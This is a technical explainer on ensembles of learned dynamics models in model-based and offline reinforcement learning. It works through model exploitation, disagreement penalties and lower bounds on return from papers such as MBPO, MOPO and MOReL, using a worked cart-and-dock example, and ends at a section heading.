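# Ensembles of learned models for conservative and safe reinforcement learning, and what their guarantees require

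## What is an ensemble of learned models, and what does it measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Some agents also train a model of their environment so that they can try out behaviour in the model before trying it in the world. Any such model is inaccurate somewhere, usually where data are scarce. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same prediction task. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarcer, so a wide spread between them can be a warning that they may be inaccurate.

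### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Suppose a cart stands four metres from a loading dock, and the state is the distance remaining. A gentle push moves the cart about one metre, or up to the rubber stop if less than a metre remains, and each metre covered earns a reward of 1. A hard push moves it farther, but nobody has measured how far. If the cart jumps the stop, it falls off the dock, which incurs a penalty of 20 and ends the run.

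The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If γ = 0.9, four gentle pushes of a metre each give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps an endless sum finite and amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. The value function gives the return from each starting state. It is recursive, so the value at four metres is the reward of one push plus 0.9 times the value at three metres, or 1 + 0.9 × 2.71.

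A model-free agent learns its policy directly from real rewards. A model-based agent first fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state (and often the reward) from the current state and action, and then uses that model to find a good policy. This can require much less real data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needed 8 times fewer real samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free algorithms of the time, on a simulated runner called half-cheetah. But the accuracy of the model limits the quality of the policy, a problem central to the analysis in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Every policy has a real return in the true environment and a model return in the learned one.

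The source of the data also matters. An online agent keeps acting in the environment and adds the results to its dataset, while an offline agent has only a fixed dataset collected by an earlier behaviour policy. If an online agent's model wrongly predicts that hard pushes are harmless, the agent will push hard, lose a cart and correct the model. An offline agent cannot make this correction before deployment.

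### Model exploitation

Suppose the cart's dataset contains only gentle pushes, and a single neural network trained on it predicts that a hard push covers two metres. Two hard pushes then have a model return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, which is higher than 3.44, so a search inside the model chooses hard pushes. If a hard push actually carries the cart more than five metres, the real return is −20. This is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors. Errors that were random with respect to the search would do less harm, but a search for the highest model return favours actions whose return the model overestimates.

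Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, documented the effect in simulated robots. In the standard procedure they examined, the agent repeatedly collects real data, fits one network to all of it, and improves the policy on imagined runs inside the network until the model return stops rising. On a swimming task, the model return rose during each round of policy improvement while the real return fell.

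The usual remedies for overfitting are not enough here. A network that predicts well on held-out data will predict well on new data from the same distribution, but the policy search moves out of that distribution towards states where data are scarce. Checking the policy from new starting states does not help much either, because the check uses the same network, with the same errors.

Later measurements support this account. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) ran the algorithm of Janner and colleagues on four simulated robots and compared the model's error on data from all past policies with its error on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy. The error on the current policy's samples was higher. Training the model to convergence on the stored data barely reduced that error, so stopping training too early did not cause the gap.

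Kurutach and colleagues changed three things in the standard procedure. They fitted several networks to the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. They picked one of these networks at random to predict the next state at each imagined step, so that a policy could not keep exploiting the errors of a single network. (They updated the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization, a method that limits how far one update may move it.) After every five updates, they computed the share of networks in which the new policy had a higher model return than the old one. When that share fell below 70%, which with five networks means fewer than four, they allowed a few more updates for it to recover. If it did not, they stopped and collected more real data.

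On six simulated locomotion tasks, from a swimmer to a humanoid, the method matched model-free algorithms with roughly a hundredth of the real data. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. But the method needed a lot of computing time, mostly to train the networks. The four-legged "Ant" task took about 110 hours on one graphics card.

Their ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, are perhaps more instructive than the main result. Using the mean or median of the five predictions as the next state did not prevent overfitting, and performance on half-cheetah fell in the later rounds. Keeping one network for a whole imagined run also let the policy exploit that network's errors. Choosing a network at random at every step was the most robust option across tasks. More surprisingly, using the policy's real performance to decide when to stop the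 updates, which no agent could do in practice, was not the best rule, because it stopped them so early that the agent explored little and its model stayed poor.

These results come from experiments, and the paper has no theorem to support them. Kurutach and colleagues assumed a known reward function and an environment without randomness. Their runs lasted only 100 or 200 steps. Janner and colleagues point out that shortening the benchmarks this way avoids the long model-generated runs in which model errors compound.

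### How to build an ensemble

The networks of Kurutach and colleagues predict a single next state. Most later ensembles use networks that output a Gaussian distribution instead: a mean μ and a variance σ² for each quantity. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcome y which, up to a constant, is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ².

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. If a network's prediction of the cart's next position is off by 0.5 metres, the loss is about 10.2 with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 metres, −0.19 with σ = 0.5 and 0.72 with σ = 2. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so minimising it over many examples pushes the predicted variance towards the typical squared error.

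*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) compared this loss with the common shortcut of training networks on squared error and treating the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. The shortcut did worse on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve. Combining several Gaussian networks helped most far from the points.

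The members also have to differ from one another. One way to achieve this is to train each member on its own resampled dataset, made by drawing N points at random with replacement from the N available. Chua and colleagues and Janner and colleagues both did this. Each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their networks worse. For them, random starting weights and shuffled data were enough to make the members differ. This can work because training a neural network is a nonlinear optimisation, so different starting weights usually lead to different final weights even on identical data, as *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations* (2024) notes. Both methods remain in use. Five members is a common size. Chua and colleagues found it sufficient in all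 their experiments, and a more recent preprint, *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), uses five-member ensembles of this kind as its baseline.

Ensemble members tend to agree near the data and differ away from it because the loss counts errors only at the data points. Training therefore pulls every member towards the same outputs there and, since networks are fairly smooth functions, towards similar outputs nearby. Farther out, the loss doesn't directly constrain the predictions, which depend on how each network extrapolates from its own weights. For example, three curves fitted to the same cluster of points have to run close together at the cluster but can diverge far from it.

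However, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the members share an architecture and most or all of their data, and so can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. How often they do so has to be measured.

Disagreement between the members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more data would remove. The variance that each member outputs is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment itself. Suppose the cart's wheels slip a little on each push, and the data contain no hard pushes. A few dozen recorded hard pushes would show how far a hard push moves the cart on average, but even a million would not make the next one exactly predictable. A single Gaussian network cannot capture both kinds of uncertainty, because its variance takes arbitrary values on inputs far from the data, as Chua and colleagues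 point out. In their experiments, ensembles of Gaussian networks did best on every task but the simplest. Single Gaussian networks came next, slightly ahead of ensembles without a variance output, and single networks without one came last. Modelling the noise therefore helped at least as much on those tasks as having several members.

### Three members and two pushes

Here are three members' predictions of the mean distance left after one push, with the cart starting at four metres. A negative distance means the cart has gone past the stop and off the dock.

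| | Gentle push | Hard push |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Member B | 3.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Member C | 2.9 m | −1.5 m |
| Average | 3.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Disagreement (standard deviation of the three means) | 0.08 m | 1.47 m |

For the gentle push, the deviations from the average are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. Their mean square is 0.0067, and its square root is 0.08. For the hard push they are 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0, with a mean square of 2.17 and a root of 1.47. The members are about eighteen times as far apart on the action that the dataset lacks. (Each member also outputs a variance for the slipping wheels, and the full predictive variance of the ensemble adds the two parts together.)

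One hard push followed by gentle pushes of a metre each has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 3.71 under member A, 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 under B, and −20 under C. Under the average prediction, the cart stops half a metre short of the dock and the return is 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.95, which is higher than under any single member. Averaging the predicted positions removes the fall that member C predicts, and this may be part of why the mean prediction failed to prevent overfitting in the experiments of Kurutach and colleagues.

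Their stopping rule would have caught this case. The hard push improves on the gentle policy under two of the three members, or 67%, just short of the 70% threshold. The hard push would have passed if four out of five members had been optimistic, because the rule counts how many members show an improvement, regardless of how bad the outcome is under the rest.

### Four uses of disagreement

An agent can mix the members by drawing one at random for each imagined step, as Kurutach and colleagues did. A third of the imagined hard pushes then end in a fall, so the expected return of the hard push is (3.71 + 3.9 − 20) / 3, or about −4.1, which is far below that of the gentle policy. Mixing requires no new parameter, but it protects the agent only in proportion to the share of members that predict a bad outcome and how bad they predict it will be.

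The agent can also penalise disagreement by subtracting λ times the spread at each state and action from the reward at that step. In this example, the penalty is applied to the average prediction, and the spread is 0.08 at every gentle push. With λ = 1, the figure for the hard push falls from 3.95 to about 2.4 and the figure for the gentle policy falls from 3.44 to about 3.2, so the agent pushes gently. With λ = 0.25, the figures are 3.6 and 3.4, so the agent pushes hard and sends the cart off the dock. The agent's choice therefore depends on λ, which the ensemble does not determine.

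A stricter method is to score each policy by its lowest return under any member. The hard push then scores −20, while the gentle policy returns between 3.3 and 3.5 under every member. This method has no λ to choose, but one badly trained member can make the agent reject a good policy.

In the remaining use, the agent follows its new policy while the risk looks acceptable and otherwise hands control to an older, trusted policy that acts cautiously. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking cost, meaning harm counted separately from reward. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

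A single method can combine these uses. Wendl and colleagues first define their pessimistic estimate as the worst case over all plausible models. That worst case is intractable to compute, so they replace it with a penalty on uncertainty, which they prove is at least as cautious under their assumptions. An agent can also train several estimates of the value function instead of several dynamics models, and use the spread of those estimates in much the same way.

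### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers in this field call their methods safe in different senses, and being safe in one sense does not imply being safe in another. Wendl and colleagues note that safety has several meanings in the literature.

One sense is a lower bound on return. Janner and colleagues look for a guarantee that the real return is at least the model return minus C, where C depends on the model's error and on how far the policy has moved from the data. Such a bound can be correct but of little use. If C is 5, a model return of 3.8 for the cart guarantees only a real return of at least −1.2.

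Another is no loss against a baseline, meaning that an update must not perform worse than the existing policy. The same inequality guarantees this if the new policy's model return exceeds the baseline's real return by more than C, because the new policy's real return must then also be higher than the baseline's. For the cart, with a baseline of 3.44 and C = 5, the new policy would need a model return above 8.44. No policy can earn more than 4 on a four-metre track, so this guarantee permits no update. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that when the model error is high, there may be no policy that meets this condition.

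The last is a cost below a limit. The agent works in a constrained Markov decision process, which has a cost function as well as a reward function, and a policy's expected cumulative cost must stay within a budget. Wendl and colleagues require this in every episode of learning, not just for the final policy.

A policy can easily satisfy one of these and violate another. Suppose a better-aimed hard push lands the cart exactly at the stop in 98 runs out of 100 and sends it off the dock in the other two. Its return is 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.52, which is better than the gentle policy's, but it breaks any limit that allows at most one fall in a hundred runs. A cart that never moves stays within every limit on falls but earns nothing, which is well below the baseline. Even a policy within its cost budget can occasionally have a terrible run, because the budget applies to the average over runs.

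## How far can a learned model mislead about a policy's return?

A lower bound on return is the model return minus a constant C, which has to cover the model's errors over a whole run. A model that is slightly wrong about every step can be very wrong about a long run, because an early error can put the imagined run in a state the real run would never reach. Many bounds in this field start from an exact formula for the total error in return.

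### Swapping one step at a time

The formula is the telescoping lemma. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) proved one version in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) adapted it to offline reinforcement learning in *MOPO*. The offline version follows.

Fix a policy, and suppose that the model and the real environment have the same reward function and differ only in their dynamics. Let Wⱼ be the expected return when the first j transitions come from the model and all later ones come from the real environment. W₀ is then the real return. As j grows, Wⱼ approaches the model return, because discounting makes the remaining real steps negligible. So

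model return − real return = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Now compare Wⱼ with Wⱼ₊₁. Both runs spend j steps in the model, so they collect the same expected rewards and arrive at the same distribution of states and actions. Only the next transition differs: it comes from the real environment in Wⱼ and from the model in Wⱼ₊₁. After that, both runs continue in the real environment, where the next state s′ is worth its real value V(s′). The difference that this one transition makes is

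G(s, a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) under the real dynamics,

discounted by γʲ⁺¹ because s′ comes j + 1 steps after the start. Adding up all the steps gives

model return − real return = E[γG(s₀, a₀) + γ²G(s₁, a₁) + γ³G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in the model.

Suppose a cart shuttles between two docks forever and earns 1 per trip. On each trip a wheel breaks with probability 0.005, and a broken cart earns nothing from then on. A model fitted to a few dozen trips without a breakage might predict that the wheel never breaks. With γ = 0.99, the return predicted by the model is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 66.9. By the lemma, each simulated trip adds an error of G = 0.005 × 66.9 = 0.334, which is the probability of a breakage times the value lost. The discount factors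 γ + γ² + … add up to 99, so the total error is 99 × 0.334 = 33.1, the difference between the two returns.

The lemma is an equality, so a wrong prediction matters only if it changes the next state's value in the real environment. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and errors at states that the policy never visits in the model have no effect.

Luo and colleagues proved a version that instead uses the model's value function and the states that the policy visits in the real environment. An agent can compute the model's value function, but it has to run the policy in the real environment to see those states. The other version uses model states, and an offline agent can generate as many of these as it likes, but it doesn't know the real value function that this version also requires.

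### If rewards are bounded

To turn the offline version into a bound, Yu and colleagues replace the unknown value function with something known about it. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, every value lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). They measure the one-step error by a distance d, the largest difference between the model's average and the real average of any function with values between −1 and 1. (They call this the total variation distance, but it is twice the usual one.) Then G is at most d × r_max/(1 − γ) in size, and

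|model return − real return| ≤ γ × r_max × d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model. The environment can be random or discontinuous, and the bound still holds.

With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 99. No policy can have a return above 100, so with a one-step error of 1% the bound guarantees almost nothing. The factor 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, appears twice because an error can occur at any of about 100 steps, and each error can affect about 100 steps' worth of reward.

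The shuttling cart has exactly this one-step error, since a difference of 0.005 in the probability of a breakage gives d = 0.01. Its gap in return is 33, well below the bound of 99. The bound is loose partly because it allows negative rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values span a range of 100 instead of 200, and the bound falls to 49.5.

The rest comes from counting errors that no longer matter. If the model and the real environment run side by side, sharing their random draws as far as possible, they separate with probability at most 0.005 at each step, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least 0.995ᵗ. Their rewards are the same until they separate and differ by at most 1 per step afterwards. Summing this gives 33.1, so no environment with these rewards and this error at every state and action can have a larger gap than the cart's. The usual proof instead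 adds 0.005 for every step, so its bound on the probability of having separated exceeds 1 after 200 steps. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also attributes the looseness of existing bounds to how they treat compounding probabilities, and derives a bound that is tight including its constants and grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

The table compares the two calculations at other discount factors, with rewards between 0 and 1 and d = 0.01.

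| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Standard bound on the gap | Largest gap that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The standard bound on the error in a policy's predicted return and the true worst-case error are both small enough to be useful at short horizons. At long horizons, the bound is too loose to rule anything out, and even the true worst-case error amounts to most of the return.

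A model with a 1% error need not mislead by 99, or even by 33. The worst case requires every error to point the same way and to eliminate all the reward the agent could still earn, whereas many prediction errors shift a joint or a wheel slightly and the policy recovers. But because of model exploitation, an agent can't count on errors to cancel. The calculation shows that a small one-step error is not enough by itself to certify a policy over a long horizon.

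An error of 0.01 is also harder to achieve than it sounds. For two bell curves of equal width, the means must be within about 1.3% of a standard deviation of each other. If wheel slip gives the cart's position a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the model has to predict the average position to within 0.6 millimetres.

### If values change smoothly

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a gentle push always leaves the cart 3 metres from the dock and the model always predicts 2.99 metres. The true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is at its maximum, as it would be if the model predicted zero. The bounded-reward version is therefore nearly useless for deterministic environments unless the model is exactly right.

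The alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions it is simply the distance between them, here 0.01 metres. Yu and colleagues combine it with the assumption that the real value function is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that two states x metres apart differ in value by at most Lx. The bound becomes

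|model return − real return| ≤ γ × L × (average Wasserstein distance) / (1 − γ).

For the cart under gentle pushes, value changes by at most 1 per metre. With γ = 0.9 and a model error of 1 centimetre, the predicted and true returns differ by at most 9 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.09, on a return of 3.44.

That calculation does not hold at the edge of the dock, where the value drops by 20 between stopping at the rubber stop and going just past it. No finite L can account for such an abrupt drop, so the assumption fails where a wrong prediction is most dangerous. Yu and colleagues say the assumption is generally impossible to verify from offline data, and they prefer the bounded-reward version unless there is prior knowledge of the environment.

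The Lipschitz version has one explicit horizon factor, but L can contribute a second. Suppose one step under the policy moves two nearby states at most K times as far apart, and rewards change by at most Lᵣ per metre. Then L can be as large as Lᵣ(1 + γK + γ²K² + …) = Lᵣ/(1 − γK), if γK is below 1. When K = 1, the second factor is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound again grows with the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, reducing K from 1 to 0.9 lowers that factor from 100 to about 9. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for deterministic environments under strong smoothness conditions, with 1/(1 − γη) in place of one horizon factor, where η depends on the policy and the learned model.

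K also controls how quickly the predicted states drift from the true ones. If each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by K, the error after n steps is at most ε(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). With K = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε, but with K = 1.1 it can pass 1,000ε within 50 steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identified the learned model's Lipschitz continuity as central to errors in both multi-step prediction and value estimates. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents constraining K during training as one way to limit compounding errors. But the environment may still change abruptly, and a constrained model that cannot represent such a change, like the edge of the dock, will be wrong there.

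### Model error and policy change

Both versions of the bound need the model's error at the states that the new policy visits, but the agent can only measure it on data from an earlier policy. Janner and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately in the theory behind their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization. Let εₘ be the model's average error, in the usual total variation distance, on states from the policy that collected the data (at whichever time step it is largest). Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the old and new policies. They prove that the real return is at least the model return minus

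C = 2γ r_max (εₘ + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ).

The proof uses the old policy as an intermediate point of comparison. It first bounds the difference between the real returns of the new and old policies, then the difference between the old policy's real return and the new policy's model return.

This extra step makes the bound much looser. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, εₘ = 0.005 and no change of policy, C is 99, as before. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's by 1%, C rises to 499. With a perfect model and the same 1% change, C is still 400, even though the real gap is zero.

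Janner and colleagues call this analysis overly pessimistic and try to limit the error by using the model less. Their branched rollouts start from real states in the stored data and run for only k steps in the model. As k grows, one part of the bound shrinks because the imagined data follow the new policy for longer, and another part grows because model errors accumulate. Leaving out the common factor 2r_max, lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps reduces the first part by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and increases the second by (εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always larger, so the bound, taken literally, implies that the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

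The problem is the 2ε_π penalty, which assumes that the model may be completely wrong wherever the new policy does something new. Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy and measured their loss on later policies without retraining. The loss rose as the policies moved away, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If the error under the new policy, εₘ′, is known, the penalty for an extra step falls to εₘ′/(1 − γ), and adding a step to a k-step rollout improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than εₘ′. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error εₘ′ is half the policy change ε_π, 11 if it is nine-tenths, and zero if it is equal or larger.

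This argument can guide the choice of k, but it gives no usable guarantee. With ε_π = 0.01 and εₘ′ = 0.005, the best rollout length reduces C from 200 to about 169, which is still above the return's upper limit of 100. The argument also relies on an extrapolated estimate of εₘ′, so it is no longer a proof.

The experiments support short rollouts better than the theorem does. On a simulated one-legged hopper, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these trained worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. A model-free agent given about as many updates per real step, but no model data, learned only slightly faster than usual. Model returns and real returns on the hopper were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to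 underestimate the real return, even though the bound was in the hundreds.

Wang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return using the model's average error on the states the current policy visits in the real environment, plus terms that grow when the training data come from very different past policies. They conclude that the model should train mostly on data from policies close to the current one. Their bound also contains the volume of the state space, which is infinite if states are unbounded. It is therefore more useful as advice on weighting data than as a guarantee.

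*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) bounds the change in real return from one policy to the next. Every term in the bound's penalty contains the policy change, so the penalty is zero if the policy doesn't change, however bad the model is. But the penalty uses maximum errors over all states and actions, which are intractable to compute and may block useful updates. In practice, the paper replaces these maxima with averages and estimates the model's error from the ensemble's disagreement, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

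### A framework for steady improvement

Luo and colleagues set three conditions that a penalty must meet for repeated updates to improve the real return every time. They call the penalty a discrepancy bound, D(M, π), for a model M and a policy π, and define it relative to a reference policy, the one that collected the latest data.

- For every policy within a distance δ of the reference policy, the real return is at least the model return minus D.
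- D is zero if the model is exact.
- D is the average of a known, differentiable function over real runs of the reference policy, so that the agent can evaluate every candidate on the same batch of data.

In each round, the agent jointly chooses the policy and model that maximise the model's predicted return minus D, while keeping the policy within δ of the old one. Subtracting D favours models that fit the data, and among those the search favours the one that predicts the highest return. The method is therefore optimistic about the model, which encourages exploration, even though it maximises a lower bound. It needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, and Luo and colleagues used a single network in their experiments.

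The proof of improvement is short. Write M* for the true dynamics and (M₁, π₁) for the chosen pair, with π₀ as the old policy. Then

real return of π₁ ≥ return of π₁ in M₁ − D(M₁, π₁) ≥ real return of π₀ − D(M*, π₀) = real return of π₀.

The first inequality holds because D is valid near the old policy. The second holds because the search chose the highest-scoring pair of policy and dynamics, and the old policy with the true dynamics was one of the pairs it could have chosen. The final equality holds because D is zero for an exact model.

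The real returns therefore never fall, and since they are bounded above, they converge. Luo and colleagues also show that the limit is the return of a local maximum. Some subsequence of the policies approaches a limiting policy. If a better policy existed within δ/2 of that limiting policy, a late round of the search could have paired it with the true dynamics and scored higher than the pair it chose, which is a contradiction. The policies themselves need not converge, and a much better policy may exist farther away.

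This last argument holds only if D is zero for an exact model even after the policy has changed. The constant C of Janner and colleagues does not meet that condition. Using C would still prevent a decline, but the agent could stop at a policy even when nearby policies are better, because a penalty in the hundreds outweighs any possible gain.

The theorem requires that the class of models contain the true dynamics and that the search find the best pair exactly, which no one can guarantee for neural networks. It does not require a deterministic environment, but the simplest D that Luo and colleagues construct assumes that the dynamics and the model are deterministic and that the policy's value function in the model is Lipschitz. This D multiplies the average distance between predicted and real next states by γL/(1 − γ) and adds a term for the change of policy. In a random environment, even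 an exact model would miss the observed next state, so this average error would not fall to zero as the framework requires.

In its simplest form, the term for policy change depends on the size of the state space and stays positive even for an exact model. Luo and colleagues note that the model's largest error over all states can take its place. This error is zero for an exact model, but it cannot be determined from a finite sample. They also propose a D that compares the model's values of the predicted and real next states, which removes the dependence on the state's units. This D contains a maximum too, and a refinement only reduces that maximum's weight. None of these constructions fully meets all three conditions.

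With finite data, the guarantee becomes approximate. If no policy within δ is better by more than ε, the agent has reached its goal. Otherwise, the next update gains at least ε/2 with high probability. The number of real runs needed per round grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of parameters in the policy and the model. Luo and colleagues' dynamics network has 250,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so for ε = 0.1, p/ε² is at least 25 million, before constants and logarithms. In their experiments, they collected 10,000 real steps per round, or about 20 full-length runs.

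The algorithm in those experiments, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization, also drops the limit on policy change and the optimistic choice of model, which tended to make training unstable. It alternates between small updates of the model and small updates of the policy. On five simulated robots, it needed one million real steps to match or beat what model-free Trust Region Policy Optimization reached in eight million. It does keep the bound's use of the plain distance between predicted and real states, and training on this distance worked better than training on its square in four of the five tasks.

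## How does penalising disagreement give a lower bound on return?

An agent that can estimate its model's error at each state and action can use that estimate to subtract a penalty from the reward at each imagined step. A policy then loses much of its predicted return only if it goes where the model may be wrong, whereas Janner and colleagues subtract one large constant from a policy's model return. Yu and colleagues used per-step penalties in their offline algorithm, MOPO, and proved that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, provided that the error estimate is never too small.

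### The penalised reward

Let d(s, a) be the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one, and let u(s, a) be the agent's estimate of that distance. The estimate is admissible if

d(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and action a.

This has to hold everywhere, including at states and actions missing from the data. The agent then replaces the reward r with r − λu and keeps the learned dynamics. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search the resulting penalised decision process for a good policy.

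The theory also fixes λ. By the telescoping lemma, each imagined step contributes an error of γG to the model return, and with bounded rewards G is at most d × r_max/(1 − γ). Since d is at most u, setting λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalty λu at least as large as that error, so

real return ≥ model return − λ × (expected discounted sum of u) = penalised return.

If values change smoothly instead, λ is γL and u has to bound the Wasserstein distance.

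Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest reward is 2. A known route gives a reward of 1 per step, and the model predicts it exactly, so its return is 10. The model predicts that an unfamiliar route gives a reward of 2 per step, for a return of 20, but the error bound u on this route is 0.1 at every step. Then λ = 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, and the penalty is 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 per step. This reduces the unfamiliar route's reward to 0.2 per step and its return to 2, so the agent takes the known route.

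Since d is twice the usual total variation distance, u = 0.1 allows the model to be wrong by 0.05 about the probability of an event. In the worst environment consistent with this, each step has a 5% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −2 for ever, and the unfamiliar route returns 7.6. The bound of 2 is lower than it needs to be, but the agent is still right to refuse the route, because 7.6 is less than the familiar route returns. With u = 0.07, the penalised return is 7.4 and the agent refuses again, although the unfamiliar route would now be better even in the worst case, where it returns 10.4. The agent switches only when u falls below 1/18, or about 0.056.

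### Why the theorem has a factor of two

A lower bound for every policy doesn't show that the policy with the highest bound is any good, because all the bounds might be very low. The main theorem of Yu and colleagues deals with this. For any policy π, let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u over its runs in the model. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, then for every π,

real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π).

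The proof is a chain of comparisons:

real return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π = model return of π − λε(π) ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π).

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The last step allows for a model that underestimates π's return by as much as λε(π). So the penalty and the model's underestimate can both cause the agent to miss a good policy.

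For the unfamiliar route, ε is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If that route really returns 20, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen policy returns at least 20 − 36 = −16. Comparing with the known route gives a more useful guarantee of at least 10, because u is zero there. If u were 0.01 along the known route, that guarantee would drop to 10 − 3.6 = 6.4.

Yu and colleagues expect ε to be small for the behaviour policy, because the model was fitted to its data. The new policy should then do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. But the bound guarantees this only if ε is small compared with 1/λ. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and an error bound of 0.01 at every step, the theorem allows the new policy's return to be 198 lower than the behaviour policy's, which is almost the whole range of possible returns.

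### Halting at unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. A detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's total variation distance from the truth (in the usual sense) is at most α. A pair where the model is accurate still counts as unknown if the agent cannot guarantee this.

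In the pessimistic decision process, known pairs follow the model's predicted transitions, while unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ there at every step. In the theorem, κ equals R, the size of the largest possible reward, so HALT is as bad as the worst possible future.

Let T be the number of steps before a policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment, with T infinite if it never does. This is the hitting time. If the agent knows how runs start, the theorem gives two inequalities for every policy:

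pessimistic return ≤ real return + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

pessimistic return ≥ real return − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ].

(An error in the distribution of starting states adds another term to each bound.) The proof uses an intermediate process that has the true dynamics at known pairs and goes to HALT after unknown ones. Swapping a real future for the worst possible one can't raise the return, so the pessimistic return can be too high only because of model errors at known pairs. The swap can make it too low by up to the difference between the best and worst futures, 2R/(1 − γ), discounted by how late the policy reaches an unknown pair.

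In the route example, 2R/(1 − γ) is 40, so a policy that takes an unknown action immediately can lose up to 40 in the comparison. A policy that first takes one after 20 steps can lose up to 4.9, and one that first does so after 50 steps can lose up to 0.2. Bounds that depend on the share of time spent outside the data are weaker. For a policy that leaves the data after 20 steps and never returns, such a bound is 49, while the bound based on the hitting time is 4.9.

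If the search is exact, the two inequalities together imply that the trained policy falls short of the optimal one by at most 4γRα/(1 − γ)² plus the optimal policy's hitting-time term. More data can reduce α, but the hitting-time term remains as long as the optimal policy needs actions missing from the data.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid this loss in general. They construct a chain of states in which the data show the right action only at the first state and at the last, which gives the reward. A learner has to guess at every state in between, and it takes so long to reach the end that its loss matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

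### Improvement over the behaviour policy

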